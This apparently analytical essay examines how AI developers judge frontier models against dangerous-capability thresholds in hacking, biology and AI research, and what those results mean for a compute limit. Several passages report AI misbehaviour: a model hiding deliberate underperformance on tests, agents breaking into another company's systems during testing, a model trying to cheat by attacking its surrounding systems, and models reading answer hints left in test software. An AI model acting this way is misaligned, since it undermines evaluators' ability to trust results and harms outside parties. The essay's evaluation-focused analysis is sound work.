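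Suppose a company rules an ability out when it is 95 per cent sure a model lacks it, and rules it in when it is 95 per cent sure the model has it. A model with a 6 per cent chance of having the ability then falls into the same "cannot rule out" group as one with a 94 per cent chance. A model can also enter the group without improving, if experts lose confidence in the tests used to rule the ability out.

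How long a developer remains unable to rule out a dangerous ability depends partly on how easy the ability is to test. Hacking is easier to test because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a tester can safely try one on an isolated machine. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the threshold, after expert-led tests in which it broke into a hardened browser and operating system.

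Nobody can test a biological weapon that way. In early 2025, as METR notes, OpenAI described some of its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. More than a year and a half later, OpenAI was still treating Astra as High in biology only as a precaution, and said that studies of novices in real laboratories might change its conclusion. Anthropic has gone further, judging that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

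Ruling out an ability is also hard, because a model can fail a test despite having the skill. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons rests mostly on sessions in which people worked with the model and it failed to show expert judgement. Those failures are weaker evidence if the model would have succeeded with better prompts or tools. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to do badly on a test and hide it, could usually do so undetected. This doesn't show that Astra holds back without being told to, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that a skill is missing.

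Companies can therefore err in either direction when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. Gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias them towards finding that it has not, and recommends intermediate warning levels. Google has since added similar "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. But when companies apply safeguards as a precaution, a list of models "treated as High" will probably include some that do not reach that level. This makes the list a poor guide to how many models are dangerous, though it is still a good guide to which ones need safeguards.

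Developers also change their thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Later that month, Anthropic raised the threshold to the ability to replace the whole research staff or double the pace of progress, a definition it clarified in April. It used this higher threshold when it later found Opus 5 "not close to" replacing its researchers. Without the definitions, the two statements seem to show that models moved further from dangerous capabilities in 2026.

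The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached. There will therefore always be a next threshold, and the newest model will almost inevitably be somewhat close to it, however safe or dangerous the model is.

### Near in score, in compute or in time

People who agree on a threshold can still measure the distance to it in several ways. Companies most often publish test scores. For example, OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. The warning mark was 80 per cent, the score of a panel of experts. Astra scored 63 per cent if refusals to answer count as wrong, which is 17 points below the mark, and 90 per cent if they count as right, which is 10 points above it.

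Estimating how far away a dangerous capability is in time means forecasting when models will reach it. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it tests more often if progress speeds up. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

Distance in compute is the factor by which effective compute would have to grow for a model to reach a dangerous capability. Anthropic once planned its tests around a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that it would catch a model well before the model became dangerous. In October 2024 it admitted that its methods could not give confident predictions of such a buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the rate Anthropic used as an illustration,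 it would grow sixfold in about ten months.

These measures can give very different results. In an invented example, a model gets each step of a fifty-step cyberattack right 90 per cent of the time and scores 75 per cent on laboratory advice. Suppose the attack becomes dangerous when the model completes all fifty steps 50 per cent of the time, and the advice when the score reaches 80 per cent. Suppose also that each tripling of effective compute halves the error rate per step of the attack but adds only one point to the advice score.

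| | Score now | Dangerous score | Growth in effective compute needed | Time at 9× a year | Time at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty-step attack | 0.5% | 50% | 23× | 17 months | 34 months |
| Laboratory advice | 75% | 80% | 243× | 30 months | 5 years |

Measured by training compute, the attack is about ten times closer to being dangerous than the advice, even though their scores make the advice look almost dangerous and the attack look far from it. The time needed to reach the dangerous attack depends on how much compute a developer can use. A company that already has the chips for a training run 23 times larger could reach it within months. Under a cap that holds training compute fixed, better methods alone would take almost three years.

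The factor in the fourth column is the one that matters for a compute limit, and Anthropic could not estimate it with confidence. A company's report that its model is a few points from a warning mark is very little help in deciding whether to set the limit at that model's training compute, ten times as much, or a tenth as much.

### From a crossed threshold to a catastrophe

Good evidence that a model has crossed a company's threshold doesn't show that a catastrophe is now likely. Google defines its critical levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". OpenAI judges the likelihood of severe harm separately, taking its safeguards into account, which is how it could rate Astra Critical and still release it.

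The difference can be large. Imagine that twenty groups a year try to make a biological weapon and that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI. With unrestricted help from a model, one in 100 succeeds. Finally, suppose that safeguards stop nineteen groups out of twenty from getting that help. These figures are invented, but they give:

- without the model, one successful attack every 50 years;
- with the model and its safeguards, one every 34 years;
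- with the model and no safeguards, one every 5 years.

The model's ability is the same in the last two cases. If only two groups a year were trying, all three intervals would be ten times longer. Better vaccines or screening of DNA orders would reduce the damage from each success.

Google lists several such factors in its assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, including how widely it releases the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the company's policy, considers misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is more convincing for fraud or routine hacking than for an epidemic, where the first serious misuse might already be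 catastrophic.

Google also considers whether other companies' models already offer the same ability with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is fair for a single release, but every company can use it, and the total risk can grow even when each release seems to add little. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem in its policy and concedes that one developer cannot solve it alone. In this respect, a rule that binds every developer has an advantage over thresholds that companies set for themselves.

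Harm can also come from a model below the top threshold. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was running them through a hacking test. Neither Astra nor a malicious user was involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products, which these agents lacked, would have prevented the break-in, and it judged a more capable model safe enough to sell.

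### Models that are stolen, released or modified

Supporters of a ban can reply that a company's safeguards may not stay with the model. Anyone who obtains the model's parameters can run it without the company's filters and train away its refusals. Google gives this as the reason for protecting the parameters of models that reach its critical levels.

Barnett argues that containing a dangerous model would be much harder than never training it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but running one takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training routinely leaves many copies on different machines, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted them all. A ban on training therefore has to be based on what a model could do in the wrong hands, which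 is what the companies' thresholds describe.

This reply addresses the objection about access but not the ones about defences and intent. In the invented example, stealing the model raises the rate of attacks from one every 34 years to one every 5. That is a grave increase, but the rate still depends on how many groups try and how well society is prepared. Google recommends less than the strictest security for models that can greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because defenders could automate their work too. It reserves its strongest recommendation for models that can fully automate AI research, since a thief with enough chips could use such a model to build a far more capable one.

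The reply also makes it harder to defend Barnett's view that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers only weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and the company judges that Mythos 5.1 meets that threshold. If helping someone make such a weapon counts as causing catastrophic harm, a stolen copy of Mythos 5.1 would be catastrophically dangerous, and governments would have to monitor how people run existing models, which Barnett considers prohibitively difficult. If such help doesn't count, the treaty can leave existing models in use, but its supporters can no longer cite the novice thresholds as evidence that models have come close to the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

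## What the models of 2026 can do in hacking, biology and AI research

By December 2026, the evidence that frontier models have dangerous abilities was much stronger for hacking than for biology or AI research. Testers had watched models break into real software and take over simulated company networks. They had tested models' biology skills mostly with written questions and prediction problems, and their AI research skills with small engineering tasks.

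### Hacking tests in the spring of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve hidden text. On a cyber range, a simulated network, it must chain dozens of steps across many machines, as a real intruder would.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take people 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model,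 Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The result also depended on inference compute. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it neared the cap. A higher cap would probably have raised the score without further training, and a limit on training compute would not prevent such gains.

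OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished The Last Ones too, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. NIST, the American standards agency, reported that even the open-weight Kimi K3 finished it in 1 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model could go from finishing 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 by raising its reliability on each step from 96.3 to only 98.4 per cent.

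AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a developer cannot keep a general-purpose model harmless just by not teaching it to hack. That favours limits on general training over limits aimed at hacking alone, although it doesn't show how much general training is too much.

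### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. It had rated every earlier model High at most, including Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model qualifies as Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, which are systems deliberately made difficult to attack, without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal.

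*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and stopped any work on the model that did not meet the new controls. Earlier, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

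These pauses give some support to the view that testing a finished model comes too late, since a leading developer treated training itself as risky. But OpenAI resumed once it had better isolation and monitoring, and did not conclude that runs of that size were too dangerous.

The September rating drew on both automated benchmarks and tests supervised by experts. Astra got its highest score on ExploitBench, one of the least informative of these benchmarks. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and the model must turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but OpenAI suspects that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from memory.

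OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used less text to do so. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported, which it couldn't have remembered from training.

The expert-led tests matter more because the targets were real products in wide use. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, then supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. In 29 hours it found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.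 Against a hardened operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into complete control within 12 hours.

The security company Irregular tested the model independently. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's system card give results from Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, in which models try to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, and from CyScenarioBench, in which they try to carry out a full attack. The table shows these results alongside those of two other tests from the system card.

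| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code (best of four tries) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software of the kind used to contain AI agents | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, all levels | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 63% | 14% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 30% | 15% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 39% | 17% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
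| CyScenarioBench, average success | 59% | 27% |

Astra is clearly much better than Sol at every difficulty level except the highest. The difficulty labels are a weak guide, though, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which casts some doubt on the Critical rating. OpenAI's experts had watched Astra defeat a hardened browser and operating system. The two sets of tests used different targets and may have allowed different amounts of time and computation, so both results can be right. But OpenAI's first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the expert-led tests produced two reported successes. The rating was reasonable in September and based on good evidence, though open to some dispute.

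### The Zero Energy test

For its next tests, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a new range called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges had a weak path built in, but its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with no planted path, which tests whether a model can find one for itself.

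AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. The time and cost figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
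| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate is probably at least about 78 per cent, though it may be below 100. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An hour of attack cost roughly $10 in every case, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra mainly because it finished sooner.

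The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The test still left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

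How much the missing safeguards matter depends on who is attacking. A member of the public has to get past both the model's refusals and OpenAI's monitoring systems. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But someone who stole a copy of the model could train it to stop refusing, so a test without safeguards is the right way to judge the danger from theft.

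The absence of defenders is a bigger gap, because a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 15 hours, during which a competent security team might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. Avoiding notice also seems to be a weaker skill. In a set of short exercises run by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 per cent on evasion. Because of the mistake in the set-up, the test is better evidence of what the model can do with some access than of whether it could get that access for itself.

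Constantin reports that, despite these reservations, AISI said the results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second of OpenAI's two conditions particularly well, because the models found their way through a secured network without human help. The NCSC responded the same week. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it said the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

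GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, which might have suggested a comfortable margin before models became dangerous. Astra, the next major model, solved it every time it completed a run. A compute limit that relies on keeping models some margin below a dangerous ability therefore has to allow for the possibility that one new generation will cross the whole margin.

### Attacks on real systems

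*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems by accident in the summer of 2026, while their developers were testing them. The models mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. These incidents resulted more from poor containment than from great skill. A model much weaker than Astra can do damage if its developer gives it the wrong access.

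The danger depends on how a model behaves as well as on what it can do. OpenAI built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model working on very hard hacking tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never tried. By this measure Astra, the more capable hacker, was less likely to cause an accident, but the result gives no reassurance about people who deliberately order an attack.

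Criminals seem to be using simpler tools. In September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable increase in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise to attackers combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

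The increase is therefore evidence that AI has caused harm, but not that attackers have used Critical ability. AI made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. A compute limit just below Astra would not have prevented them, because attackers used models that already existed, and the attacks did not require Astra's level of skill.

### Biology: help for novices

OpenAI assumes that a novice trying to make a known biological weapon would struggle most with laboratory work, especially the practical knowledge that experts rarely write down. Four of its tests measure how well models solve problems of that kind. The table gives each test's warning mark, which is based on human experts' scores, and OpenAI's two scores for Astra.

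| Test | Questions | Warning mark | Refusals wrong | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The most striking result is in virology, where Astra scored more than twice the average of 36 virologists, even with its refusals counted as wrong. The virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on the test, which gives credit for a question only if the answer includes every true statement and no false ones. Astra also beat the warning mark on unpublished procedures, whether its refusals were counted as wrong or correct. On unwritten practical knowledge, it beat the mark only if every refusal was counted as correct, which is generous.

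Astra did worse than the experts on published procedures but better on unpublished ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that learned biology by reading. Different experts set the two baselines, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, the mismatch suggests that the tests may not measure a single skill of "laboratory troubleshooting".

OpenAI treats Astra as High because it passed three of the four tests. The company is considering retiring two of those three because they may no longer distinguish one strong model from another. It also warns that some apparent jumps since earlier models come mostly from how it counts refusals, since Astra refuses more often. On unwritten practical knowledge, Astra's adjusted score is similar to its predecessors'.

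SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also found uneven results. Its scores exclude questions that a model refuses. Astra scored 57.8 per cent on its virology test, the highest result SecureBio had seen. But Astra scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9 per cent against 66.5) and further below it on another knowledge test (61.6 per cent against 67.6).

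Whatever OpenAI changed in training Astra, and however much more compute it used, Astra is far better than Sol at hacking but knows barely more biology. A forecast that treats dangerous capability as a single quantity that rises with compute would have missed this difference.

### Biology: help for experts

A model reaches the higher biological threshold if it can help experts make something new and highly dangerous, or can do the whole job by itself. To test for this, OpenAI gives models experimental data and asks them to predict unpublished results. Most of the problems come from ordinary research and are only stand-ins for weapons work. Where refusals would interfere with the test, OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Where OpenAI reports two scores for Astra, the better one is given below.

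| What the model predicts | Warning mark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a virus shell assemble properly | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Which animal cells some bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How viruses that infect bacteria evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

Astra missed every mark, most of them by a wide margin. This is fairly good evidence that it could not replace the scarce expert, but it depends on the marks being well chosen, and OpenAI says they are hard to set. For three of the four tests, OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, along with some comparison data in one case. A different panel could easily have set the mark for virus shells at 0.5, and Astra would have passed.

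OpenAI retired two tests of this kind because small flaws made their scores unreliable. In the first, the model had to find the one protein out of five that would attach to its target. OpenAI had deliberately not told the model how many right answers there were, but some intermediate versions of the model worked it out from a label left in the test software. Astra scored zero on this test and Sol scored 7.6 per cent. The second test scored models against a prediction program instead of laboratory results, so a model could do well by copying the program's mistakes.

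According to Constantin, OpenAI had tightened its controls by June as its models neared the top threshold for biology. In the September results, the models look further from that threshold, except possibly on virus shells. OpenAI changed its tests between the two dates, so the results don't show that the models got worse.

Astra improved more on computational biology. SecureBio asked a helpful-only version to rebuild biological AI models from published papers on its own, and it reached 83 per cent of the published performance, up from 69 per cent for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could design usable proteins within the limits on time and computation. On a test of evading biosecurity screening, its average score barely changed, from 0.726 to 0.728. It produced the first answer to earn full credit, but SecureBio's experts doubted that the approach would be efficient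 or reliable in practice.

### What trials with people could settle

A model that answers written test questions better than virologists may still be of little use to a novice. The questions describe an experiment clearly, include the relevant details and have a definite answer. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, may describe the problem wrongly, or may lack the skill to carry out the model's advice. But a patient beginner can ask many follow-up questions, which a one-shot test does not allow.

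An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps novices. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without the model, give both groups the same harmless laboratory tasks, and compare how many succeed. OpenAI lists earlier laboratory studies of this kind among its evidence, but the results it presents for Astra are test scores. The size of the real uplift remains unknown until a trial gives a clear result for a model like Astra.

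Such trials need many participants. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices could complete a difficult procedure using the internet alone, and that a model doubled this to 10 per cent. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A trial with 50 in each group would probably miss it. A null result from a small trial is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a result from one laboratory procedure is weak evidence about a project that requires many.

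Developers also release new models faster than researchers can run careful trials. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a six-month trial of the earlier model would have finished after its replacement came out.

The evidence is strong enough to justify the safeguards companies have added as a precaution, but not yet strong enough to estimate how much more likely a biological attack has become.

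### AI research

Five tests support OpenAI's rating of Astra as below High in AI self-improvement, each covering part of the work of AI researchers and engineers. In the one closest to everyday research, a model must find the cause of real faults in OpenAI's own experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of 41 (78 per cent), a clear improvement on Sol but still below the warning mark. OpenAI considers debugging a likely early sign of faster research, because it takes a lot of researchers' time and requires more searching than invention.

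In another test, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. The score is the percentage reduction in training time. The best human solution scores 72.4 per cent, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast as in the starting version. Astra scored higher than Sol. It also performed strongly at writing fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware.

The remaining tests cover machine-learning competitions and post-training. For post-training, the model gets an unfinished open-source language model, one Nvidia H100 and five hours to improve that language model's score on a particular benchmark. It must choose the data and the method and run the training. It earns full marks for matching the developers' own finished version.

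These skills are useful, but they were tested at a tiny scale. One H100 running at full speed for five hours performs about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, and DeepSeek used more than 180,000 times as much to pre-train V3. In a run that large, thousands of chips have to work together, some problems appear only at full scale, and a mistake can waste months of work and millions of dollars. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's success at training a small model doesn't show that it can design and run frontier training. None of the five tests requires the model to decide which research question is worth pursuing, which may be the hardest part of AI research to automate.

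Benchmark scores also don't translate directly into faster progress. Suppose that debugging takes 30 per cent of a researcher's time and a model makes it ten times as fast. The researcher then finishes the same work in 73 per cent of the time, a 1.37-fold speed-up. Even instant debugging would raise this only to 1.43. To double the pace, which is one of Anthropic's conditions for automated AI research, the model would have to at least halve the total time the work takes, including time spent waiting for experiments to run.

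OpenAI's rating rests on the benchmarks, but the best evidence would be a measurement of how much more a research team achieves with the model than without it. OpenAI uses Astra-based agents for coding internally, and it replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to check whether the model misbehaved. That indicates heavy use of AI agents, but staff may still spend much of the time saved on checking the agents' work. Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5 supports the same conclusion as OpenAI's rating. Both are consistent with AI already speeding up research by a useful amount, though less than the thresholds.

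### No figures for training compute

In hacking, the evidence shows that models can attack well-protected systems without human guidance, though not yet against active defenders. In biology, Astra is treated as meaningfully helpful to a novice only as a precaution, and Mythos 5.1 only because a company judged it to be. Neither model meets the standard of replacing a rare expert. In AI research, the evidence does not show that models can automate a research team's work, and none of the tests comes close to measuring superintelligence.

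The argument for a compute limit also depends on knowing each model's training compute, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not published for the models described here. OpenAI describes Astra's training data and the use of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs), but does not give the number of parameters, tokens or chip-hours, so outsiders cannot estimate the compute with the 6ND formula or from the hardware.

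Whether a compute limit could have prevented Astra depends on the missing figure. If OpenAI used ten times as much compute for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, a limit between those amounts might have prevented a model with Critical hacking ability, at least for a while. If it used about the same amount and improved the training method, no compute limit could have allowed Sol and stopped Astra. The tests show that one model can break into Zero Energy and the other cannot, which fits both explanations equally well.

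## What benchmark scores can and cannot show about distance from danger

Without published training compute figures for the newest models, people often judge how close AI is to danger by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A single benchmark soon stops being useful, because early models fail almost all of its tasks and later ones pass almost all of them. Researchers have therefore built scales that cover a longer stretch of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number, and METR's time horizon rates a model by how long a person would take to do the tasks it can complete.

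### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, which publishes the index, assumes that each model has a general ability, θ, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Plotted against ability, this is an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. An invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 would give these scores:

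| Ability | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Ten points of ability add less than two percentage points at the bottom of this curve and 38 in the middle.

Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, choosing the values that best reproduce the whole set of results. This works because the results overlap. If an old model and a new one were never tested on the same benchmark, Epoch can still compare them through a third model that was tested on both of their benchmarks. Each model needs at least four benchmark results. Adding a model or benchmark can slightly change the estimates for models whose own results have stayed the same.

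The units are arbitrary. Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, as Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows, while models without long reasoning have gained 6 points a year.

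Epoch revised the method on 4 November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new Bayesian version, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the range as scores come in. This gives a sounder estimate of the uncertainty and lets Epoch compare two models directly.

Two weeks later, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) described a problem with perfect scores. A logistic curve never reaches 100 per cent, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability unless someone first replaces it with a slightly lower one. On the invented benchmark above, replacing it with 99 per cent implies an ability of 173, and with 99.9 per cent, 185. Results from harder benchmarks reduce the effect, but the best models get perfect scores most often and have the fewest harder tests, so the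 problem is likely to be worst at the frontier.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines METR's 50 per cent time horizon for a model as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

To find it, METR first has skilled people do each task. It pays them extra for speed or success, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The model then attempts the same tasks. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, which can be written as:

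P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50 per cent. With a 12-hour horizon and an invented β of 0.6, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes, and 95 per cent only on tasks of about five minutes. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

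From GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the horizon rose from two seconds to 50 minutes, doubling about every seven months. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

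The 12-hour figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about two years of progress at the original rate. The interval is so wide because few of the tasks were hard enough for the newest models, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges. Human completion times for many of the longest tasks were also estimated rather than measured.

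METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Starting from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours in February, that rate would give about 57 hours in November, while a seven-month doubling time would give about 29. Both figures are extrapolations, not measurements of the latest models.

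### Ranking models is easier than measuring the gap

The two scales show fairly similar rates of progress. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year on the index, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to Newsroom America's figure. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found that progress accelerated on both scales during 2024, by 90 per cent on the index and 40 per cent on the time horizon.

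But agreement about the pace does not give ECI points a fixed meaning. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to an IQ test, in which the modelling assumptions determine how far apart the scores are. Suppose someone doubled every distance on the index above 150 and stretched the benchmark curves to match. The predicted benchmark scores and the ranking of the models would stay the same, but the latest models would seem to have improved twice as fast. Epoch's data can show that Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-5, but whether the 24 points between them are a bigger advance than the 20 between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends on the choice of curve.

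That choice now affects a real safety threshold. METR studied AI research at Anthropic in November and estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thinks AI's contribution to AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic would reach its threshold for AI research if automation doubled the pace of progress. On METR's central estimate, it may therefore already have reached it, even though its models cannot replace its research staff.

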